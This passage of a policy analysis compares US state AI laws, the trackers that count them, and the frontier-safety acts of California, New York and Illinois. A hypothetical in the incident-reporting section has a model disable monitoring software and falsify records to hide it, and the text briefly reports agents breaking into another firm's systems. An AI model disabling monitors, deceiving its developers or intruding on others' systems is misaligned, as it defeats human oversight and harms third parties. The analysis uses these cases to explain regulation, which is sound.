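Bills have also become less likely to become law. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 99 laws from 634 bills in 2024 and 144 laws from 1,208 bills in 2025, so the enactment rate fell from about 16 percent to 12 percent. If states again enact 159 laws in 2026, from more than 1,500 bills, the rate would be below 11 percent, though this figure is rough because it combines two trackers. The election may be one reason for the decline. Brennen and colleagues had expected that some legislators might introduce "marquee messaging bills", meant more for campaign speeches than for enactment.

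The enactment rate also depends on the subject. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) reports that in 2025 states enacted 68 of 301 deepfake bills (23 percent) but only 9 of 83 health care bills (11 percent). A company deciding which bills to prepare for would learn more from these rates than from the overall number of bills.

### Why the trackers disagree

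Published totals for 2025 range from 20 laws to 159. Most of the difference comes from the trackers' choices about dates and subjects.

The counts of 131 and 159 laws differ partly because they were made on different dates. CCIA's Trevor Wagener reports 131 laws from 1,134 bills. On 21 November 2025, MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) listed 136 laws from 1,136 bills, which is so close that Wagener may have used a slightly earlier version of the list. (MultiState gave the enactment rate on that date as 10 percent, but its numbers work out to 12 percent.) By the end of the year, MultiState's count had risen to 144.

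The figure of 131 is also easy to assign to the wrong year, because Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), from the university's AI institute, gives exactly 131 state laws for 2024, up from 49 in 2023. Goodwin reports that Stanford counted 150 for 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes 2025 as a record year for state legislatures.

MultiState's count of 144 laws and NYU's count of 159 both cover all of 2025, so the remaining difference probably comes from how each defines an AI law. NYU counts data center laws separately, so they don't explain the difference. CAID (2026) lists 108 AI-related bills in Colorado since 2017, but AI is the main subject of only 38, so a tracker could reasonably report either number, depending on its definition.

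Some trackers leave out whole subjects. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) covers bills that affect private developers and deployers, but excludes those on government use, insurance, education, deepfakes, elections and some other subjects. Deepfakes account for nearly half the laws that MultiState counted in 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) is also limited, to bills that could directly or indirectly affect private-sector AI. Two other counts are broader but less exact. Transparency Coalition's count (2025) stops in late October, and *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) gives rounded totals for the year.

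| Source | What the 2025 count covers | Bills | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and colleagues (NYU) | Whole year | Not given | 159 |
| Stanford, as reported by Goodwin | Whole year | Not given | 150 |
| MultiState | Whole year | 1,208 | 144 |
| Wagener, of CCIA | Cut-off date not given | 1,134 | 131 |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | Whole year, rounded | More than 1,000 | About 100 |
| Transparency Coalition | To late October | Nearly 600 | 73 |
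| Future of Privacy Forum | Possible effect on private-sector AI | 210 | 20 |

The trackers' enactment rates for 2025 vary less than their totals. The rate was about 9 or 10 percent in the Future of Privacy Forum's count and about 12 percent in the counts by MultiState, Wagener and the Transparency Coalition.

Trackers' counts differ even on a subject as narrow as chatbots. For 2026, NYU found more than 100 chatbot bills and 14 new laws by July. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) puts the number of bills at nearly 100. In late June, MultiState counted twelve states with companion-chatbot laws, including laws from earlier years. Comparisons between years are therefore safest within a single tracker, so NYU's two July figures are more useful than a comparison of its total with another tracker's.

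### How many laws regulate companies

CCIA objects to duties on companies, but most state AI laws impose none. Many fund research, set up task forces or set rules for how state agencies use AI. In 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum found that most of the enacted bills it tracked concerned government use of AI or state investment rather than direct obligations on industry.

The most detailed study of this point is Jared Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), from the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank on marriage and family policy. It tests a claim by David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, that states were "going in fifty different directions". Sacks had cited 1,200 bills introduced in 2026. Hayden instead examined 276 laws enacted from 2023, the first year of sessions after the release of ChatGPT, through 2025, using public data from MultiState and the National Conference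 of State Legislatures.

The largest groups of laws by subject were government use and task forces (85 laws in 34 states), deepfakes (82 laws in 38 states) and consumer protection (69 laws in 28 states). Education, state budgets, health care and economic development made up the rest. The counts add up to 370, so many laws appear in more than one group.

Only 33 of the 276 laws, or 12 percent, contained rules specifically for AI developers or deployers, and 12 states had passed them. For 2025, Hayden cites 26 such laws out of 136 enacted and 1,136 bills introduced, so about 2 percent of that year's bills became laws that directly regulated AI companies. He concludes that the states are approaching a consensus on matters such as transparency, safety and accountability, and that their laws do not form a dangerous patchwork.

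The count is good evidence against treating 1,200 bills as 1,200 rules. But the total of 33 depends on Hayden's judgment of which laws were specific to developers or deployers. His memo also describes 24 laws on automated decisions, 19 on transparency and 10 on chatbots. Some of these overlap and some apply only to public bodies, but another researcher could reasonably count more than 33. The study also ends before the 2026 chatbot laws and Illinois's audit law, which place duties on companies.

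Hayden's finding that only a small share of laws regulate AI companies also doesn't show how much of a burden those laws impose. One California law on frontier models may matter more to OpenAI than fifty laws on school curriculums, and twelve states are enough to create conflicts if they include the largest markets.

His argument for a consensus has a similar gap, because legislators who share a concern can still write different rules for it. California and Colorado both require businesses to tell people when software helps make important decisions about them, according to Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026). In California, a business must also assess the risks to privacy beforehand and answer requests to opt out within 15 days. In Colorado, from January 2027, it must instead notify people within 30 days of an adverse decision and offer an appeal to a human reviewer where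 "commercially reasonable". Hayden would count this as agreement on transparency, but a company subject to both laws would have to set up two procedures, which is what CCIA objects to.

Hayden accepts that Congress may override some state laws but wants it to leave room for stronger protections for children and consumers. He also grants that some lobbies have more influence than others over which laws pass, so enacted laws are an imperfect guide to what Americans want.

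### Who sponsored the laws

CCIA's word "bipartisan" could mean several things, and the evidence differs for each. In the strictest sense, a bill is bipartisan if both Republicans and Democrats sponsor it, and most AI laws don't meet that standard. NYU found sponsors from both parties on 32 percent of the AI laws enacted in 2025 and 31 percent of those enacted by July 2026. Counting only primary sponsors, the legislators mainly responsible for a bill, the share was 11 percent in 2025 and 7 percent in 2026.

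Sponsorship did not become more bipartisan between the two years, and by the narrower measure it became slightly less bipartisan. But many legislators who would vote for a bill never sponsor it, and in a state where one party holds a large majority, sponsors may not need the other party's support. CCIA claimed only bipartisan interest in regulation, which requires much less than joint sponsorship.

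### Similar laws in states run by either party

CCIA's claim is much better supported if "bipartisan" means that both parties regulate AI when they are in power. By July 2026, about 61 percent of states with a Republican trifecta (control of the governorship and the whole legislature) had enacted an AI law that year, compared with 69 percent of states with a Democratic one. Tech Policy Press also found that the parties were addressing more of the same subjects than in 2025. The clearest example is the 2026 laws on companion chatbots, more of which came from Republican trifectas than from Democratic ones. Republican-run and Democratic-run states also both acted on AI in mental health care, on professional licensing and on sexual images made without consent.

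The partisan divide narrowed on AI, at least, in the first half of 2026, although Brennen and colleagues at NYU had predicted that the divide in technology policy as a whole would keep growing that year. In their report on 2025, they described "deepening partisanship," with Democratic states concentrating on privacy, taxes and antitrust, and Republican states on children's online safety, data centers and cryptocurrency.

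The bipartisan interest that CCIA describes is real for AI in general but much weaker for the guardrails it discusses at most length. California, New York and Illinois, the states that have enacted safety duties for frontier developers, all have Democratic governors and legislatures. Those three and Massachusetts, also run by Democrats, are CCIA's four most active states on guardrails. The parties also differ on chatbot bills, with Republican-backed ones more likely to require strong age verification and parental oversight.

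### How legislators voted

Votes on final bills look more bipartisan than sponsorship does. Connecticut's SB 5 passed both chambers by wide margins, and the Colorado Senate approved a rewrite of the state's AI law by 34 to 1. Fortune (2026) took the nearly unanimous support for Illinois's frontier bill as a sign that Republicans were willing to work with Democrats while the federal government had not acted. Illinois is one of the three states with frontier duties, and its vote shows that a Democratic legislature can pass a law with support from both parties.

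But legislators can have different reasons for passing a bill by a lopsided vote. Connecticut's legislators agreed on SB 5 after twice failing to pass a broader bill. In Colorado, the 34 senators voted to reduce the duties in an existing law, so members who wanted strong regulation and members who wanted none could both prefer the new version to the old one. Final votes also leave out bills that never reach one, such as Utah's HB 286.

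### What voters think

There is less direct evidence about voters, and most of it concerns data centers. In Wisconsin, 69 percent of voters thought the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits, according to a poll cited in an April 2026 MultiState update. The state is closely divided between the two parties, so that share probably includes many voters from each. In the Wisconsin city of Port Washington, 66 percent voted to require voter approval for data-center tax incentives. Neither result is much evidence of voters' views on chatbots or frontier models, since a resident may object to higher electricity bills without having a view on who should audit OpenAI.

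Election results suggest that supporting regulation does not seriously hurt candidates with voters, though people choose candidates for many reasons. MultiState reports that Leading the Future, a political committee that opposed supporters of AI regulation, raised more than $100 million but failed to defeat them. Nine winning candidates for governor in November 2026 had backed moratoriums on data centers.

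The elections will also change the kinds of bipartisan laws that pass in 2027. Democrats gained more than 500 legislative seats and six new trifectas. MultiState expects stronger AI safety laws in Democratic states such as New Mexico and Maryland, while Republicans may focus on protecting children. The Texas legislature meets again in January, and lawmakers there had already filed more than 30 AI bills by 20 November, including some on safety oversight and reports of rogue AI incidents.

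### Subjects missing from CCIA's list

The list of subjects in CCIA's release may not be complete, but it omits several on which states were active in 2026.

States including Republican-led Iowa and Democratic-led Washington enacted at least six laws in the first half of 2026 that restrict health insurers' use of AI. A typical concern is that software might reject a claim without anyone looking at the patient's circumstances. Colorado's HB 1139 bars insurers from denying coverage based solely on AI-generated data about groups. If an AI system recommends a denial, a qualified person must make the final decision, according to Engine.

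State legislatures also considered more than 100 bills on *surveillance pricing* in 2026, according to MultiState. The term means setting a price for a particular customer based on personal data, such as past purchases. New York already requires businesses to disclose the practice, and Maryland became the first state to ban it. Maryland's ban took effect on 1 October and covers food retailers and delivery services, according to Alston & Bird. Democratic Connecticut and Republican Nebraska also enacted laws on AI-enabled pricing.

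State policy changed most on data centers. For about 15 years, state laws on them had mostly granted tax breaks. By July 2026, states had enacted 28 data-center laws, many of which gave states more control over construction and operation. Oklahoma required utilities to charge large users for the costs of serving them. Alabama began to review large electricity contracts, and Idaho limited the water that data centers can buy for cooling. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on construction, but the governor vetoed it. NYU's count of 109 does not include any of these laws.

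California also extended its AI regulation further into the workplace. Its "No Robo Bosses Act" requires human review before an employer can fire someone based on an AI system's decision, and another new law requires 60 days' notice of AI-related layoffs affecting at least 50 employees.

CCIA may have left out insurers and grocery stores because they are not its main concern as a technology association. That reason explains the omission of data centers less well, since large technology companies build and use them. The omissions make regulation look more centered on AI developers than it is. They also remove some of the best evidence for CCIA's claim of bipartisan interest, because both Republican and Democratic states acted on insurance, pricing and data centers.

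### Colorado: a broad law replaced

A list of new bills and laws also shows little of where regulation shrank. The main example is Colorado, which in 2024 became the first state to enact a comprehensive AI law. Legislators wrote it to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, insurance and health care. It gave developers and deployers a *duty of care*, an obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. It also required deployers to carry out impact assessments and tell people about their use of high-risk systems, and developers to publish reports on the risks of their products, as Hayden describes.

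Under the 2024 law, an employer that used software to rank job applicants would have had to assess in advance whether the software might treat some groups unfairly, and keep a record of that assessment. Supporters wanted such checks because rejected applicants can rarely tell why the software gave them a low score. Industry groups objected to the burden, and Governor Jared Polis asked legislators to revise the law so that it did "not hamper development and expansion of new technologies".

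Legislators could not agree on a revision in a 2025 special session and only postponed the law to 30 June 2026. That autumn Polis set up a working group, which published a narrower proposal in March 2026. Meanwhile xAI, which develops the Grok models, challenged the law's constitutionality in federal court. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and in April a court order paused enforcement before the law took effect.

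The lawsuit put more pressure on legislators, but it can't have started their retreat from the law, because they had already delayed it once and the working group had published its replacement before the court's order. A pause in enforcement also doesn't settle whether the law was constitutional.

Polis signed the replacement, SB 189, on 14 May. It takes effect in January 2027, and only the attorney general can enforce it. The law drops the duty of care, risk management programs and impact assessments, but developers must still supply documentation. It keeps the idea that people should know when an automated system has materially influenced an important decision about them, and adds the notices and appeals that Alston & Bird describe. In August the attorney general published draft rules to fill in the details.

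Under the new law, a rejected applicant gets a notice and perhaps a review by a person. The employer no longer has to check the software for discrimination before using it. Discrimination remains illegal, as Hayden points out, but the applicant or the state would have to discover it afterwards.

Counting enacted AI laws can overstate how much regulation grew. SB 189 would add one to the 2026 count, although it reduced what companies have to do. The 2025 act that postponed the original law would also count as a new AI law.

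Other states have moved in the same direction. Brennen and colleagues report that dozens of comprehensive bills on algorithmic discrimination were introduced in 2025 and all of them failed. They link the change partly to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity programs. By July 2026, Brennen was describing the "near total collapse" of broad protection against such discrimination.

Legislators have replaced some of the broader regulation with rules for particular uses. Colorado passed laws on insurance, AI in mental health therapy and chatbots in the same session as SB 189. California's privacy regulations still require businesses to assess the risks of automated decisions in advance. New York's Senate passed a bill modeled on Colorado's original approach, with independent audits of high-risk systems, and sent it to the Assembly in June.

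## Safety laws for frontier developers

After Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, two large law firms described it differently to their clients. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as adding to "an emerging patchwork" of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents it as the third law built on "the same core regulatory template", after California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

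These three laws test CCIA's complaint about fragmentation better than the total number of state bills does, because they apply to the same few companies at the same time. A company that sells a chatbot nationwide can't easily avoid any of the three states. If the laws conflict or require three separate compliance programs, CCIA has a strong case on the subject it discusses most.

### What the three laws share

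All three laws use the same thresholds as Connecticut's SB 5: more than 10^26 operations to train a model and, for a *large* frontier developer, group revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The operation count includes the original training run and any later adjustments through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on large developers.

These definitions are almost identical in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The three acts also define catastrophic risk in the same way, with the same thresholds as SB 5: 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. To qualify, an incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level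 help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escapes the control of its developer or user.

The main duty of a large developer is to publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The three laws require the framework to cover the same ten topics. For example, the developer must explain how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds) from theft. It must also cover the risks of models it uses only internally. The developer largely decides what these policies say, but it must follow them once they are published.

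A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an old one. A large developer's report must include summaries of its risk assessments. A system card, which many companies already publish with each model, can serve as the report. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

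Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties. They must report serious incidents, publish a basic transparency report and not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. But the main penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but not face those fines.

New York's law originally differed more from California's. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and an amendment signed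 on 27 March 2026 replaced the text with one modeled on California's. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final law does not require third-party audits or include whistleblower protections, and its fines are lower than originally proposed.

### Where they differ

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
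| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the normal report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
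| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in this law | Yes |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Registration with the state | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Highest main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for that penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

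The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and far less for the leading AI companies.

California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. Companies may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The Californian protection is the more detailed. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees. In New York, employees must rely on other laws. (Connecticut has the reverse combination, since SB 5 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers but does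 not require a published safety framework.)

Unlike California, New York and Illinois require large developers to register. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement that lists its offices, contacts and main owners. A privately held company must list everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more. Developers also share the state's cost of running the program, and those that fail to file can face penalties of $1,000 a day.

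Some differences between the laws are easy to miss. California and Illinois require a company's framework to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires a description "in detail" of how the company handles it. Illinois requires summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format. New York's new office may write further rules, including reporting requirements, so the state's law could again diverge from California's without another vote in the legislature.

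All three laws allow federal rules to replace some state duties. California and New York may let a company meet their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules in place of its whole act, but only if those rules also require equivalent independent audits. None of the three laws accepts a report filed in another state. Accepting such reports would remove some of the duplication that CCIA dislikes without changing any company's safety duties.

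### The Illinois audit

The audit requirement is the largest difference between the three laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an August 2026 comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, reports that early versions of the RAISE Act required outside audits, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. It also reports that California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

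The Illinois audit works as follows:

1. **Choosing an auditor.** From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, the company must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have experience of working with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.
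2. **Giving access.** The company must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.
3. **Checking compliance.** The auditor examines whether the company has substantially complied with the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports and related duties. This includes the company's internal controls and whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework.
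4. **Writing the report.** The auditor describes any material deviations, the company's reasons for them and possible improvements. The report must also explain the audit's methods, name the people who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it.
5. **Publishing the results.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the state. It may remove trade secrets and material that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

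The auditor mainly checks whether a company follows its own framework, and does not certify that the company's models are safe. A company with a vague or undemanding framework could therefore pass more easily than one with strict limits. Companies' frameworks vary in quality. CSIS cites risk-management ratings by SaferAI in which the best company scored only 34 percent.

The company also chooses and pays its auditor, who may want to be hired again the following year. Financial audits have the same conflict of interest, but they rest on long-established accounting standards. Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few exist yet for frontier AI. The law only partly meets Schruers's condition that lawmakers first define what an audit measures, because it specifies what auditors must check and report but not how demanding their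 tests must be.

Even so, the audit adds a check that the California and New York laws lack. Under those laws, the public learns about a company's compliance mostly from the company itself. From 2028, the audit will require someone with access to the unredacted documents to sign a statement about whether the company did what it promised.

CSIS worries that Illinois may discourage independent researchers from this work, because auditors could be penalized for not meeting their obligations. The bill that both chambers passed gives little support to that concern. Its main penalty section applies to large frontier developers, including those that fail to arrange an audit, and sets no fine for auditors.

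### How Illinois passed its law

SB 315 had been inactive for more than a year when its sponsor, Democratic senator Mary Edly-Allen, filed the first of four amendments on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed it by 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House by 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Eight of the eleven Republican co-sponsors were senators, and only one of those eight, Sue Rezin, signed on before the Senate vote. The other seven joined on the day of the House vote or in the next three days, when the bill was certain or almost certain to pass.

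No House Republican voted against the audit requirement. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, the sponsor called the act a "bipartisan law" that would put safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) informs constituents of the same duties without criticizing them.

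OpenAI came close to supporting the rules but did not support separate state laws. On 2 June, four days after the bill cleared the legislature, it published a plan for federal regulation. The plan proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law and then preempting the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI called this "reverse federalism". Since it asked Congress to apply these duties nationwide, OpenAI was probably not trying to escape them altogether, although it may have hoped to soften them in the process.

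Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law while states were debating their bills. CSIS compared nine frameworks and ranked Anthropic's among the lightest, noting that it lacked the security measures found in all the others. Anthropic supported the publication of safety frameworks, but its proposal would have required less than Illinois now does.

### A serious incident in all three states

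Suppose a company has $2 billion in annual revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. At 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, its safety engineers discover that the model has been disabling monitoring software during routine work inside the company and falsifying records to hide this. They conclude that the behavior has materially increased the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack, though nobody has been hurt.

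The three laws define a *critical safety incident* in the same four ways. Two require death or bodily injury, and another requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company's discovery fits the fourth definition, so it must report as follows:

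- **Illinois:** by 9 a.m. on Thursday, 4 March, to the emergency management agency and the attorney general.
- **New York:** by the same time, to the new office in the Department of Financial Services.
- **California:** by Tuesday, 16 March, to the Office of Emergency Services.

If the engineers also found an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states would require the company to tell the police or another suitable authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, 2 March.

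In Illinois and New York, the 72 hours start once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't wait to report until it has finished investigating. It can correct the report later. (CSIS gives the normal deadline in Illinois as 15 days, but the law's text sets 72 hours.)

All three states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description, and their reporting forms also include a question about whether the event involved internal use. The company could write one report and send it to all three by Thursday morning, twelve days before California's deadline. The reports are exempt from public records laws, so the public might learn of the incident only from the states' anonymized annual summaries.

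One compliance program could cover most of the other duties too, and none of these laws forbids anything that another requires. The company could write a single framework detailed enough for New York, protect employees everywhere as California requires, and publish its risk summaries in the format that Illinois wants. It would still need to register separately in New York and Illinois and pay fees to both. From 2028 it would also need the annual audit that Illinois requires, but the other two states don't require any audits.

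Many real incidents may not qualify at all, which is a more serious problem than the different deadlines. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they caused no reported injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. California's law, the only one of the three then in force, would apply only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth definition requires. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that state laws may be poorly equipped for similar events. It also discusses a May incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

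The model in the example was easy to classify because its behavior closely matches the law's wording. A company whose agent broke into another firm's computers without deceiving the agent's developer might not have to report the break-in to any of the three states under these laws.

### CCIA's objections to these laws

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the leading guardrail laws, so their texts are a fair test of CCIA's complaints about broad definitions, complex compliance rules, expansive liability and harm to innovation.

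The definitions of who is covered are as narrow as Connecticut's, so a startup that builds an application on someone else's model does not become a frontier developer. Some terms are open to dispute. For example, a company must publish a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but the laws don't define that phrase. Each large developer must instead explain in its framework how it decides, which gives the company more certainty but also lets it set the standard itself.

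The compliance rules are long, but much of the work was already familiar to the companies. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that their reports were not consistent or complete enough. The registrations, quarterly summaries and Illinois audit go beyond this voluntary practice. CCIA's objection on this point is therefore stronger against Illinois than against California.

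The signed laws offer little support for CCIA's warning about expansive liability. New York and Illinois expressly rule out a private right of action. In California, only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, though employees can sue over retaliation. None of the three laws makes a developer automatically liable for a user's crime, and New York's law confirms that a large developer can argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

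The version of the RAISE Act that CCIA opposed in 2025 was harsher than the one that takes effect in January 2027. Governor Hochul did not veto the bill, but she shared part of CCIA's concern about unclear obligations, and the amendments resolved much of it. The public record does not show how much CCIA's opposition contributed to the amendments.

The claim about innovation is harder to judge because nobody can observe how quickly companies would have progressed without SB 53. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and it evidently has not stopped companies from releasing more capable models.

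### What two comparisons found

CSIS compared six state bills with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, an international set of commitments made by AI companies in Seoul, and Anthropic's proposal. It concluded that they agree on how to govern frontier models but not on what to govern. All nine frameworks call for developers to assess the risks of their models, reduce those risks, and write and publish a safety framework. They differ on which companies and models to cover, which risks to consider, and how bad an outcome must be to count as catastrophic.

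Most of that disagreement is between the United States and Europe or involves bills that failed or have not passed. In Europe, the strictest duties begin at 10^25 operations, and the code also considers risks such as large-scale manipulation. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power and required developers to be able to shut their models down. The three enacted state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, use the same thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk, so their scope is closer to a single rule than to a patchwork.

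CSIS says the laws are similar partly because legislators in different states coordinated their work, and the same companies, researchers and advocacy groups took part in several of the debates. It also suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because once California had settled on a text that industry could tolerate, other states could copy it. The resulting laws reflect what companies were willing to accept. CSIS calls the shared measures a "minimum common denominator" and doubts that they would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

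John Bailey's October comparison for AEI also finds that the three states have built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Although AEI generally favors free markets, Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. CCIA shared his concern about the pace of change in its letter on SB 5, but preferred to rely on existing law instead of new disclosure rules.

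### The computation threshold

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023, according to CSIS. The threshold is practical because a company can estimate its computation before training begins and so know in advance whether the law will apply. Legislators also hoped the threshold would separate the most capable models from the rest.

Anthropic has given strong evidence that it does not. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan argued that better training methods had contributed more to recent progress than additional computation.

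Under all three laws, a model below the threshold is not a frontier model, however capable it is. Its developer doesn't have to include it in the framework, publish a transparency report for it or report a serious incident that involves it. The attorney general could not fine the developer under these laws for failing to do so.

If most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below the threshold of 10^26 operations, at least one was presumably above it. Anthropic would then still be a frontier developer, with duties for the models above the threshold. A company that kept every model below the threshold would have no such duties, even if it had the best model in the world. California's whistleblower section is a partial exception, because it protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers from any general-purpose model, including one below the threshold. The Illinois section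 covers only catastrophic dangers from frontier models.

Anthropic may not count computation in the same way as the laws, which add any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run, so a model close to the threshold could exceed it on only one of the two counts. Outsiders can't easily check the totals. CSIS relied on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed only three models above 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Another fifteen or so were between 10^25 and 10^26. On that basis, CSIS concluded that California's threshold covered only xAI and OpenAI. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high, so even this short list may be unreliable.

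The definition of a frontier model in these laws therefore now looks too narrow, the opposite of CCIA's complaint about broad definitions. Governor Newsom raised this danger when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same computation threshold. The federal FRONTIER Act also uses it, so replacing the state laws with that bill would not solve the problem.

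Legislators could lower the threshold to 10^25, the level the European Union uses for its strictest duties. By Epoch's May estimates, that would raise the number of covered models from three to about eighteen. But a lower threshold could become outdated in the same way, and it would cover older models that nobody now considers dangerous. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would impose unnecessary regulation on relatively benign models.

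A test based on what a model can do would match the purpose of the laws better. But a developer can't be sure of a model's abilities until after training and testing, so it might learn only late that the law applies. The European Union combines the two methods by letting officials designate a model below the threshold if they judge it to pose a systemic risk. An early version of SB 53 included a weaker provision that would have let the attorney general propose adding smaller developers, subject to the legislature's approval, but legislators dropped it.

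SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it. The first report is due less than a month after Kaplan's statement. The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to change the threshold.

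### Bills that could widen the differences

Massachusetts is on CCIA's list of the states most active on guardrails, but its frontier bill, S. 2630, had not passed when CSIS completed its analysis in June 2026. The bill closely follows California's law, with the same computation and revenue thresholds, a normal reporting deadline of 15 days and no mandatory audit. If Massachusetts enacted it as written, a company that already complied with the other three laws would have little new to do except send its reports to another office.

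Republican representative Sarah Lightner introduced Michigan's H.B. 4668 in 2025, and it was still at an early stage in June 2026. It would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computation if the developer had spent over $100 million on computation for its models in the previous 12 months. Because this test measures spending rather than the number of operations, it could cover efficient models that the other laws miss. The bill would also require outside audits but let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. CSIS expects that legislators may soften the bill, as New York's legislators did with theirs.

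A plan from California would separate the states' laws more than either bill would. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom proposed strengthening the state's law with baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and the power to shut down AI systems in an emergency, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). He also wants to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Five months earlier, CSIS had found that the shutdown requirement in SB 1047 had lost support and that none of the newer state bills contained one.

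Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the proposal's future depends on his successor and the legislature. If it became law, California's requirements would again go well beyond New York's, and companies could no longer satisfy all three states with largely the same documents. Baseline standards would also specify what developers' safety measures must achieve, which current laws leave almost entirely to the developers.

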